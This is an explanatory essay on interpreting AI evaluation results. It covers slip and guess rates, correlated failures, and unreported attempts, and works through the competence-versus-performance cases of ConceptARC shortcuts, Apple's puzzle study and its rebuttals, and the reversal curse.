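Real tests don't come with slip and guess rates, so one could object that the calculations only put numbers on an opinion. The objection is right about precision, and nobody should report that a test result has moved their estimate to exactly 62%.

The direction of the change is much more certain, though, because it requires only that capable systems pass more often than incapable ones, or 1 − s > g, which Gu and Xu assume for every item that tests a skill. A tester who knows only a range for each rate can often still get a usable answer. If the slip rate is between 5% and 30% and the guess rate is between 10% and 50%, a success raises the tester's estimate that the system is capable from 50% to between 58% and 90%, and a failure lowers it to between 5% and 38%. Those ranges are wide, but neither includes 50%, so either result should change the tester's estimate.

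The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out what rates a conclusion assumes. Suppose a critic starts at 50%, sees one failure on a test with a 20% guess rate, and is then 95% sure that the model lacks the ability. The critic is implicitly claiming that a capable system would fail such an item no more than about 4% of the time. Other people can check that claim, for instance by giving the item to capable humans.

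With enough data, researchers can estimate the guess and slip rates. Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, fitted the DINA model to the answers of 2,765 language models on 903 competition-style maths problems. The average guess rate was 15% and the average slip rate was about half. At those averages, the ratio would be a little over 3 for a success and about 0.6 for a failure, so these problems are much like the awkward test in the table, and a success counts for more than a failure.

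A weakness of this method is that it uses the same answers to determine which models have a skill and to estimate the rates. If a group of models had all memorized the geometry problems, the method could classify them as having mastered geometry, and the estimated guess rate would then be too low. Evidence that problems leaked has to come from a source other than these answers.

A badly designed test can also make the rates impossible to estimate, as Gu and Xu proved. Each skill must have at least three items that need it, including at least one that needs no other skill. The remaining items must also meet a condition on how they combine the skills. In one of their examples, 100,000 simulated students took a ten-item test of two skills that broke this last condition. Two sets of estimates fitted the data equally well, one with guess rates of 20% for both of the first two items and the other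 with rates of 32% and 5%. A success on the second item would have a ratio of about 4 under the first set and about 18 under the second. Choosing better items would fix this problem, but adding more students wouldn't.

### Many results that count as few

A tester can multiply the likelihood ratios of several results only if the results are independent once the system's ability is known. If independent, ten failures with a ratio of 1/8 each would come to odds of more than a billion to one against the ability, but in practice they often share one cause.

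Suppose there is a 10% chance that the marking program cannot read a system's answers and marks them all wrong. If the program works, a capable system gets every item right and an incapable one gets a fifth of them. A single failure is then about 1/8 as likely from a capable system as from an incapable one, as on the ordinary test. But a capable system gets zero out of ten 10% of the time, and an incapable one does so about 20% of the time, so ten failures have a ratio of only about 1/2. Two right answers out of ten would be much stronger evidence against the system than none, because they would show that the marking worked, in which case a capable system would have got all ten right.

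Length limits can have the same effect. In the addition tests described earlier, eight of one Google model's eleven failures were replies that hit the limit, and a tester should not treat these as eight separate pieces of evidence.

Successes can share a cause as well. Ten passes with a ratio of 4.5 each would multiply to more than three million to one if they were independent. But if there is a 10% chance that the whole benchmark leaked, and an incapable system would then get everything right, the ten passes give a ratio of only about 4 to 1. Even a perfect score on a thousand items could not raise the ratio above 10 unless someone showed that the benchmark had not leaked or tested the system on newly written items.

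Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how much shared causes matter on real benchmarks. DROP, a reading comprehension test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong. For Anthropic models, Miller calculated a standard error (a measure of how far a score is likely to be off by chance) of 0.44 points if every question counted as independent and 1.34 points after allowing for the shared passages. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent questions, this roughly threefold increase means the 9,622 questions were worth only about 1,000 independent ones. The 2,500 questions in MGSM, which are 250 maths problems in ten languages each, were worth about 700.

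Asking the same question again adds even less. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models, warns that treating repeated answers to one question as independent makes the error look too small. Miller works out an example in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. Answering each question twice reduces the variance of the score (the square of the standard error) by a third, and answering it four times reduces it by half. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds, the same reduction as asking three times as many questions once each.

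*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual formula for error bars when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. It favours a Bayesian model that accounts for any groups of related questions.

### Luck and repeated attempts

A system with a 2% chance of success on each attempt has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. How impressive such a success is depends on what accounts for the 2% rate.

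A single success may be pure luck, as on a question with fifty possible answers. If a capable system gets that question right half the time and an incapable one guesses, the capable system is 0.5/0.02 = 25 times as likely to get it right on a single attempt. But if someone makes 100 attempts and shows only a right one, that answer loses nearly all its value as evidence. A capable system was almost certain to produce at least one right answer, and an incapable system had an 87% chance of doing so, which lowers the ratio to about 1.15.

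The 2% may instead be the rate at which a system works out a correct proof. A long correct proof is rarely produced by luck, and other people can check it. The 98 or so failures in every 100 attempts show that the system is unreliable and perhaps expensive, but they are no reason to dismiss the proof.

Success rates this low occur in practice. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and early in 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro helped solve one of them, number 281. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that the actual success rate was 1% to 2% in a database of AI attempts at these problems. The mathematician Terence Tao called the proof perhaps the clearest case of AI solving an open problem, but warned that successes go viral while failures rarely get published.

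The research group Epoch AI draws on a 2026 lecture by Tao to make the same complaint about announcements in general. It calls them "a numerator without a denominator" because they report successes without the number of attempts. In its own test, Epoch AI gave five AI systems a budget of $300 for each problem and reported every result. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems and the other four systems solved none.

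Disclosing the number of attempts can make a success much stronger evidence. For the open research problem in the table, an incapable system has a 0.01% chance of succeeding on each attempt. If a company secretly made 4,000 attempts and announced one success, an incapable system would have had a 33% chance of succeeding at least once, so the ratio would be about 3 instead of 500.

In October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of results from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Of these, 372 solved or substantially advanced an open problem, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), so its success rate was roughly 9% if each result corresponds to one problem. If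 guesses succeeded 0.01% of the time, 4,000 attempts would produce 0.4 successes on average, so selectively reporting lucky guesses cannot account for 372. The failures still matter to a mathematician who wants to know whether the model will solve one particular problem.

### Silly answers

People select failures too. In 2024 Google's AI search summaries recommended glue to keep cheese on a pizza and advised eating at least one small rock a day, and chatbots answered that "strawberry" has two r's. Sarkar (2025), in *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, argues that people who ask such questions already know the answers and want a silly one to share. Sarkar's appendix quotes Google as saying that practically no one had asked the question about eating rocks before the screenshots went viral.

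A screenshot of a chatbot's absurd answer is weak evidence of how often the chatbot fails. If one chatbot gives an absurd answer to one question in 100, another to one in 100,000, and each answers a million questions a day, the first produces 10,000 absurd answers daily and the second produces ten. Either number is enough for people to share a new example every day, so seeing one barely helps a reader tell which chatbot fails more often. The relevant likelihood ratio compares how likely such an example is to reach the reader under each failure rate, which depends on what people like to share as well as on what the system does.

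Right answers to the same questions get little credit. One post that Sarkar collected shows a model correctly counting the r's in "strawberry", with a caption joking that AGI (artificial general intelligence) had arrived. People also use the wrong answer in arguments about much bigger questions, as in Sarkar's example, "How can AI take your job? It can't even spell strawberry!"

Sarkar goes further and calls the silly answers correct, because they give the people asking exactly what they want. That may be true of the joke, but it doesn't make the advice about rocks any better, and Sarkar accepts that someone who missed the joke could be misled. Sarkar also asks researchers to stop using these answers as examples of AI failure. That is sensible for one-off screenshots but too strict for a mistake that anyone can reproduce, as many people could with "strawberry" in 2024, because a recurring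 mistake is evidence of unreliability on that item. Still, people picked that item because models got it wrong. A test of letter counts in 200 randomly chosen words would be much better evidence, whatever the result.

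## Competence and performance: when a score misleads

Slip and guess rates describe how often a test result misleads. Estimating them for a particular test requires working out what could make a capable system fail or an incapable one pass. Psychologists approach this through the distinction between competence and performance, which the linguist Noam Chomsky made famous in the 1960s in his writing about language. People who know their own grammar still lose track of long sentences. Similarly, *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* points out that blocking someone's view of a page stops them from reading it but does not take away their ability to read.

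In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between people and machines. As *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* summarizes it, he argued that scores may misrepresent what people and machines can do because researchers give them the test in different ways.

Many psychologists define competence as the knowledge behind an ability, so people can object that machines don't know anything. Millière and Rathkopf avoid that argument by defining competence as a system's computational capacity to meet some standard of success under ideal conditions, and performance as how closely its behaviour meets that standard. Their definition leaves open which conditions count as ideal. A person with a calculator can meet the standard for long division, but few people would call that mental arithmetic. Several disputes about AI are about what help a system may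 have before its success no longer counts as its own.

### Success without competence

Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic, answered questions by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied who asked the questions, whether the questioner knew the answer, and whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans did well only when he could see someone who knew the answer. *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?* reports that the cues were as slight as a jerk of the head or a turn of the body, and that people gave them unknowingly. *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research* describes how onlookers' posture and faces changed as the taps approached the right number, and how Hans had learned to respond to the change.

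Pfungst's controls settled the question because the two explanations predicted different results. When the questioner didn't know the answer, Hans would still get the sum right if he could add, but not if he was reading the questioner. His right answers came from an impressive ability to read people, not from arithmetic or luck.

A language model can also get right answers in an unexpected way. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues looked for such cases using ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler ARC-style puzzles covering 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. They asked OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for both the finished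 grid and the rule in words.

o3 completed 75.6% of the grids correctly when it received them as tables of numbers, with one digit for each colour, and could run Python code. People who saw the puzzles as pictures managed 73%. The researchers then read the models' rules. In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the values that occurred least often, sort them and take the second smallest. That happened to give the right answer, but it depended on the numerical order of the digits, which the designers had assigned to the colours arbitrarily.

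o3 gave the intended rule for 72.7% of its correct grids, Gemini for 72.4% and Claude for 80.3%. The figure for people was 91.1%, but it excludes the 18.8% of human rules that the researchers could not classify. If none of those were the intended rule, the human figure would be 74.0%, only slightly higher than o3's. People also saw no digits they could sort, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people would use similar shortcuts if they saw numbers. They reply that they are questioning the inference from a high score to humanlike abstraction, and the models' rules are good evidence against that inference whatever people would have done.

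They also ran a preliminary test close to Pfungst's method, replacing the ten digits in the public ARC puzzles with symbols such as "&" and "#". This should make no difference to a solver who sees only coloured shapes, but GPT-5.2's score fell from about 79% to 65% on the first version of ARC and from about 23% to 15% on the harder second version. Some of its success therefore depended on the digits, but most of it remained without them.

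An unexpected rule can still be a good one. Millière and Rathkopf use the term *mechanistic chauvinism* for the assumption that a model lacks an ability because it doesn't do the task as people do. A model that adds by an unfamiliar but fully general method can add. But the method has to carry over to new cases, and some of the ConceptARC rules would not. For one puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one whose colour filled the smallest share of the box around it. That rule works for every grid in the puzzle, but it would fail on a similar puzzle in which the bottom shape was not the sparsest.

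More test grids per puzzle would catch more of these shortcuts. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduced 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each and tested only models with publicly available weights. The best model got 63.5% of the grids right, but none solved all ten grids on as many as 24% of the puzzles. The second figure is less damning than it looks, because if every answer had the same independent 63.5% chance of being right, only about 1% of puzzles would have ten right answers. The successes seem to be concentrated in puzzles for which the model had found a dependable rule.

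ConceptARC also produced the opposite error. The table compares how often each model gave the right grid with how often it stated the intended rule, as shares of all 480 puzzles. The rule figures for number grids follow from the researchers' breakdown of right and wrong answers.

| Model | Number grids: right answer | Number grids: intended rule | Pictures: right answer | Pictures: intended rule |
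|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 57% | 29% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 46% | 6% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 57% | 7% | 14% |

With pictures, all three models found the intended rule more often than they completed the grid correctly. They often misjudged the grid's size. Gemini's score of 6% would suggest that it almost never understood the puzzles, but it described the right rule for nearly a quarter of them. With number grids, by contrast, the score overstated how well o3 and Gemini grasped the intended concepts, though not how well Claude did.

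### Failure despite competence

Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of *auxiliary factor*, meaning a cause of failure that is not part of the ability under test. The first is an extra demand that the test makes. Hu and Frank (2024) compared two ways of finding out whether a language model is sensitive to grammar. One was to show the model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask it to reply with the number of the better sentence. The other was to check which sentence the model gave the higher probability. The second method often gave better results. Answering the question requires judging sentences, which is a separate skill from following the rules of grammar. The experiment supports a claim that these models track grammar, but failing the question would still count against using a model as a proofreader.

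Extra demands are especially misleading when only one side faces them. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) tested people and models on sentences with nested clauses, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", where each verb has to agree with a noun several words earlier. People did better, but Lampinen (2023) pointed out that they had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no introduction to the task. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. The examples may have taught the models something new, but the second comparison was still fairer because the people had been taught too.

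The second kind of factor is a limit on how much a model can compute before it answers. A model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so it can do little work on a problem with many steps if it answers immediately, and more if it writes out its working first. Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) found that allowing more reasoning tokens raised scores on difficult maths and science tests.

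Geiping and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of computation by testing a model that can repeat its internal calculation as often as the tester chooses, without writing out intermediate steps. One test item was about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", and after more it favoured "glow sticks". The model and the question were the same each time, so the first answer was poor evidence of what the model could do.

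The third kind is interference, in which a model has a working method but another process disrupts it. Nanda and colleagues (2022) studied small networks as they learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 is 2. A network could develop a general method while it still held memorized answers, and those answers kept spoiling its results on new sums until later training removed them. Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that even a fully trained network can contain several methods at once, some more general than others. The researchers could see this only by examining the inner workings of very small networks. Interference is much harder to check for in a commercial chatbot, so it is the easiest of the three kinds to claim without evidence.

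### Is counting part of analogy?

Researchers sometimes disagree on whether a demand is extra. Webb and colleagues (2023) gave language models letter puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" The last letter moves two places along, so the answer is MNQ. The models did as well as the average person or better on these and other analogy problems.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024) then shuffled the alphabet. Suppose the new order begins x, l, k, w, b, f, z, t. If "xlk" becomes "xlb", then "wbf" should become "wbt", by the same rule as before. The models did worse with shuffled alphabets, while people were largely unaffected. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

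Webb and colleagues (2024) replied that the shuffled version also tests counting. A solver has to work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar order, which language models of the time did unreliably unless they could run a Python program. On this view, a model may correctly infer that the last letter moves two places and still give the wrong letter. Millière and Rathkopf add that people also have to keep track of steps, but they can look back at the printed alphabet.

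To decide whether a demand is extra, they ask which parts of the system cause the failure. The failure counts against the ability only if those parts also produce the system's normal successes. With the ordinary alphabet, a model may answer without counting, because it has seen so much text that it has memorized that E comes two letters after C. Counting would then be an extra demand, as Webb and colleagues argue. But this would also support Lewis and Mitchell, because the earlier successes would have depended on one very familiar alphabet.

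The two sides are defending different capability claims. The original results support the claim that the models could recognize the pattern in a letter analogy. The failures on the shuffled alphabet are evidence against the broader claim that they could complete analogies in any given ordering, an ability that includes counting through that ordering. A tester could check whether counting caused a failure by asking the same model which letter comes two places after f in the new order. If the model answers correctly but still fails the analogy, counting doesn't explain the failure.

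### When an excuse counts

One objection is that an auxiliary factor can excuse any failure. A defender of a model can blame the prompt, then the length limit, then the lack of tools, and never have to accept that the model can't do the task. The objection is fair if an excuse only has to be plausible, but it is much weaker if every excuse, including blaming the prompt, counts only when removing the factor restores performance. Hu and Frank, Lampinen, and Geiping and colleagues all met that standard, because each changed the suspected factor and the results improved. Until someone runs that test, the failure still counts as evidence against the capability, though the slip rate is less certain.

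A tester can check that the change doesn't supply the missing ability by making the same change for a system known to lack that ability. If that system also passes, the new test is too easy. Testers also have to confirm the improvement on new items, because anyone who tries enough prompts on one question will eventually find one that produces the right answer.

If the change makes no difference, the failure becomes stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability, because one other explanation has been ruled out. It still isn't proof, since a different factor might be responsible. But someone who has defended the model by proposing five factors, and seen it fail after testers removed each one, should be much less confident that it has the capability than they were at the start.

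The same standard applies to people who explain away successes. The claim that Hans was reading faces was convincing because he answered wrongly when he couldn't see a face that gave away the answer. If a model passed a test by exploiting a cue, removing that cue should lower its score, as happened in part when Beger and colleagues replaced the digits.

### Apple's puzzles

The best-known dispute of this kind began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, reported the Apple experiments mentioned earlier. They wanted to avoid contaminated maths benchmarks, so they used four puzzles that a tester can make larger without changing the rules, and checked every move with a simulator. Besides the Tower of Hanoi and Blocksworld, they used two puzzles that are less well known:

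- In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces stand on either side of a gap and have to swap places by sliding or jumping forwards.
- In River Crossing, several actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

The researchers mainly tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, two models that reason at length before they answer, and their counterparts that don't. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle, and the main models could use up to 64,000 tokens.

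The ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models on small puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond some size, which varied with the model and the puzzle, both kinds of model scored almost zero. The table shows roughly where the reasoning models began to fail.

| Puzzle | Fewest moves for size N | Size at which collapse began | Moves at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
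| Tower of Hanoi | 2^N − 1 | 7 or 8 discs | 127 or 255 |
| Checker Jumping | (N + 1)^2 − 1 | 4 pieces of each colour | 24 |
| River Crossing | varies with the boat | 3 actors and 3 agents | 11 |

Two further results made the paper famous. Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. When the researchers put a solution algorithm in the prompt, so the models only had to carry it out, performance still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalize.

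Each extra disc in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves required. To move N discs, the solver moves the top N − 1 out of the way, moves the largest disc, and then moves the N − 1 back on top of it. If M(N) is the number of moves, M(N) = 2 × M(N − 1) + 1. One disc takes one move, so two take 3, three take 7, and N take 2^N − 1. Ten discs require 1,023 moves and fifteen require 32,767. The method is the same for any number of discs, but with many discs the solver has to write out a very long list of moves without making an illegal one.

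### A joke with a good point in it

The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote. It argued that the Tower of Hanoi answers were too long for the models' output limits and that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution. The Decoder reported that Lawsen later explained the paper was a joke full of errors. In a post quoted in *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025), Lawsen called it "obvious satire" that readers had mistaken for real research, and admitted, "I'd messed up." At least one journal club had discussed it as genuine work by Anthropic researchers, and Shin (2025) published a correction. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismissed it as an "error-ridden joke."

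Each argument needs checking, even though it was written as a joke. The one about output limits mostly fails. An early version assumed that models had to write out the full list of moves at every step of their reasoning, which would exhaust a limit of 64,000 tokens at six or seven discs, about where the models failed. The revised version is based on models writing the list only once, at about ten tokens a move. That raises the limit to 12 or 13 discs, and an eight-disc solution needs only about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the allowance.

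Lawsen's revised paper instead suggests that models chose to stop early, and cites one that said it was cutting a long list short. But stopping early would leave a list incomplete without making the moves in it illegal. In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues point out that with eight discs, the first illegal move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves. They did drop puzzles with more than 12 discs, where the output limit could have mattered.

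Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the excuse with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They kept each answer short by asking for a few moves at a time, starting each request where the last had ended. The model still failed consistently at around eight discs. By the standard above, the output limit does not excuse these failures.

Lawsen's claim about River Crossing is correct. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs. The Apple team had tested larger groups with that boat and counted every attempt as a failure. Failing an impossible puzzle is not evidence of limited capability, because even the most capable system would fail. The revised Apple paper leaves those cases out. It explains that the puzzle's "dynamics shift considerably" from six pairs on, which understates the change from solvable to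 unsolvable.

Other critics were serious from the start. For example, in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) praised the study's rigour but argued that features of the experiment had confounded its conclusion.

### Small mistakes in a long list

A better explanation for the Tower of Hanoi results is that small mistakes add up, like the slipped carries in long addition. If a model gets each token right with probability p and can't correct itself, it gets all T tokens of an answer right with probability p^T. At 10,000 tokens, an accuracy of 99.99% per token gives a 37% chance of a perfect answer, and 99.9% gives a chance of less than one in 20,000. Lawsen's paper includes this calculation but rejects it as an account of what models can do, because it assumes they can't recognize their own limits and adapt.

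The same arithmetic, applied to moves, fits one of Apple's own results quite well. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disc puzzle 18.2% of the time. If its error rate per move was constant, it made about one mistake every 150 moves, which implies a success rate of 81% with five discs, 3% with nine and 0.1% with ten. Shojaee and colleagues report that R1's performance did collapse at nine discs. As with the long sums, such a steep fall is weak evidence that the model lacks the method.

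Shojaee and colleagues reply that random errors are not the main cause. They ran R1 so that it always chose the most probable token instead of sampling at random, and the collapse remained. With eight discs the model did worse than before. This rules out unlucky draws but not occasional mistakes that accumulate, because a mistaken move can also be the model's most probable one. Stronger evidence is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but failed before move 50 with twelve, which a constant error rate doesn't predict. Perhaps each move becomes harder when there are more discs to keep track of.

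*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested the idea with a variation on the puzzle. It always used ten discs, labelled them in a random order so that a memorized solution would not work, and asked for only the first part of the solution. Accuracy collapsed as that part got longer, following the curve expected if small random errors accumulate. Other processes could produce a similar curve, so the fit doesn't prove that accumulated errors are the cause. But it is consistent with the finding that supplying the algorithm did not help, since a model that already has the algorithm but makes errors in carrying it out would gain little from being given it again.

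It also changes the meaning of the experiment in which Gemini solved the puzzle a few moves at a time. Shorter requests remove the output limit, but the model still needs 255 correct moves in a row, and one mistake ruins the attempt. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues infer that the models have intrinsic weaknesses on complex problems. The result shows that the models were unreliable over long sequences, but not whether they used a faulty method or a sound one with occasional mistakes. *LEAD* (2026) describes a design that comes closer to separating these explanations. It gives the model the optimal strategy for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. A tester can then ask for one move at a time and the resulting position, and see whether the model chose the wrong move or lost track of the pieces.

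Some much smaller models really do lack the method. In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) trained models with 60 million and 124 million parameters on the same four puzzles. The best of them solved the Tower of Hanoi with one disc, which takes one move, but failed with two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five discs, which take 31 moves. Both models fail with ten discs, so a ten-disc test alone would not distinguish them.

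As with counting, whether accumulated mistakes are an auxiliary factor depends on the claim. They are an auxiliary factor if the claim is that the model knows how to solve the puzzle. If the claim is that the model can carry out hundreds of exact steps without help, the mistakes are what the test should measure, and the models of early 2025 failed it.

### Tools

In another test in Lawsen's paper, several models had to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. Their accuracy was very high and they used under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen could afford only a few trials. Performance recovers when the models don't have to write out the long list of moves. But the change also lets them recall a program instead of working one out, because programs for the Tower of Hanoi are a standard exercise and probably appear many times in the training data. Shojaee and colleagues make the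 same point when they explain why they allowed no tools. They compare the models to a student who is asked to do an integral by hand and complains that software could do it, when the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands.

Lawrence Chan, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, questions that comparison. In remarks quoted by The Decoder, he asks why anyone should judge the language model alone when the products people use already give it a code interpreter. He also sees the drop in written reasoning near the collapse as good judgement, since a solver that expects to make mistakes over thousands of steps should look for another way. He may be right, but the study offers no direct evidence for this, and the models didn't find another way.

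*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) measured how much tools can help on a different kind of problem, circuits that require many steps in sequence. On the deepest circuits, leading models got 1% right without tools and 88% when they could run code. Which score to use depends on the question. An employer deciding whether to use such a system needs the 88% figure, while a researcher who wants to know what the model can work out on its own needs the 1% figure.

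### Eleven moves

The River Crossing puzzle with three pairs is the strongest part of Apple's case. It can be solved in only 11 moves, far too few to reach any output limit. Small mistakes can't easily explain the failures either, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four here. Shojaee and colleagues rely on this puzzle when they defend their conclusions against the complaint about impossible puzzles, and they are right that the complaint doesn't apply to it.

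They also suggest that the contrast arises because larger versions of River Crossing are probably rare on the web, so the models may have seen few examples. If so, the models' skill at the Tower of Hanoi came partly from familiarity with the puzzle, and the sceptics have a point about the earlier successes as well as the failures.

But not all reasoning models failed this way, even in 2025. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable River Crossing puzzles, ten times each. The versions with a two-person boat, which can carry at most three pairs across, were among the easiest for it. The hardest was five pairs with a three-person boat, where very few sequences of moves work.

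Gemini also reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, but this version has a simple, repetitive solution. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and the solver repeats this until everyone is over. This takes 197 crossings and never separates an actor from their agent. The success shows that the model could produce a long answer, but five pairs with a three-person boat is a much better test of planning.

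The 11-move failure is therefore good evidence that the models Apple tested could not reliably handle the constraints of this puzzle. It is weak evidence for a fundamental limit on reasoning models, because another model of the same type, released in the same year, solved the small puzzles easily.

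## The reversal curse and what a failure says about mechanism

For most famous AI failures, outsiders can only guess at the cause, because they don't know what the model was trained on. The reversal curse, in which models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", is an exception. Researchers reproduced it by training their own models on invented facts, then changed the training to see what made it go away.

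### Invented celebrities

Berglund and colleagues tested whether a model that learns a fact in one order can recall it in the other. Real facts make a poor test because the training data may state them in both orders. So they had GPT-4 make up celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time". They then fine-tuned other models on these invented facts, which means they trained existing models further on a small set of new texts.

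Thirty of the facts always put the name first, and thirty always put the description first. Another thirty appeared in both orders, to give the models a chance to learn that such facts can be turned around. Each fact came in 30 paraphrases per order. The researchers then asked about the first two groups in new words. The largest model, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, gave these results:

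| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is low partly because the scoring required an exact match, which is harder with a long description than with a name. In the reverse direction, the model didn't give the right name a higher probability than a random name from the dataset. Smaller versions of GPT-3 had the same problem, and using a larger set of documents or a different family of models didn't help.

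The test on real celebrities is better known but provides weaker evidence. GPT-4 named the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Given the parent's name and asked for the child's, GPT-4 was right for 33%, even though one correct answer in ten tries counted as a success. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the second test included only pairs that GPT-4 had got right in the first direction. Berglund and colleagues call their conclusions from this test tentative because they didn't know what GPT-4's training data contained.

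"The Reversal Curse" also tested whether GPT-3 could reverse the invented facts when they were in the prompt. Given three worked examples, models of every size got between 96.7% and 100% right. The models could therefore reverse a fact in the prompt, but not one they had learned in training.

An early version of the paper's abstract called the curse "a basic failure of logical deduction". The later version drops that phrase and adds that models can reverse a fact given in the prompt. Marcus went further than either version. He called the curse a "clear, sharp failure in reasoning" and wrote that a system that can't make this inference "without special prompting" should not be running the world's software.

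### Why the training works in one direction

A model trained on the sentence "Daphne Barrington directed A Journey Through Time" learns to predict each word from the words before it. It learns to predict the film's title after seeing the name, but it has to predict the name before the title has appeared. Training on this sentence therefore raises P(title | name) but does not directly change P(name | title).

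The two directions share the same parameters, so strengthening one could in principle strengthen the other. Zhu and colleagues proved in 2024 that this doesn't happen in a simplified one-layer model. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the proof as showing that training on "A is B" strengthens the weight from A to B but not the weight from B to A. The probability of the forward answer approaches 1, while the probability of the reverse answer never rises above chance.

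One can picture the model as a large table with a row for each word it might receive and a column for each word it might produce. Training on "A is B" fills in the cell at row A, column B. Answering the reverse question requires the cell at row B, column A, which is still empty.

### Changing the training

If this explanation is right, the same facts should become reversible once the training requires the model to predict A from B. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested this on GLM, a model that can learn either by predicting the next word or by filling in blanks using the text on both sides. The training text about the invented celebrities put the name first. Two sizes of GLM got 0% of the reverse questions right after next-word training, but 88% and 74% after training with blanks. A similar method raised the scores of Llama models, which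 normally predict only the next word, by about 70 percentage points.

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) still trained models to predict the next word, but gave them each passage twice, once normally and once with the words in reverse order. On an artificial task with made-up names, models trained the ordinary way got 0% of the reversals right, while models also trained on reversed text got 100% if the words within each name stayed in order. When the names were reversed too ("Pfeiffer Lee Mary"), accuracy was 96% for two-word names but 2% for five-word names.

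The gains on real celebrities were much smaller. When a model with 1.4 billion parameters had ten tries to name a celebrity from a parent's name, its accuracy rose from 3.9% to 10.4%. But the model could produce few of these facts in either direction, so there were few for it to reverse.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, isolated the cause more directly. They trained models to restore hidden words, which brought accuracy on reversed celebrity facts to 86% for one model and 45% for another. When they repeated the training without ever hiding the item that came first, accuracy fell to 0%, and the same happened on two other datasets. This is strong evidence that the models fail on reversed facts because training never required them to predict the first item.

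Jeon and colleagues studied masked diffusion models, which learn to restore words hidden at random throughout a text and suffer much less from the curse. Hiding the name in "A is B" teaches the model to predict A when B stands to its right, but a reverse question puts B on the left. In a simplified model, the support that B gives to the answer A is the product of two numbers:

support = (attention paid to B) × (strength of the stored link from B to A)

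The stored link does not depend on B's position, although the attention does. A link learned from one word order can therefore also help in the other. Two large models of this type, LLaDA and Dream, behaved as the theory predicts.

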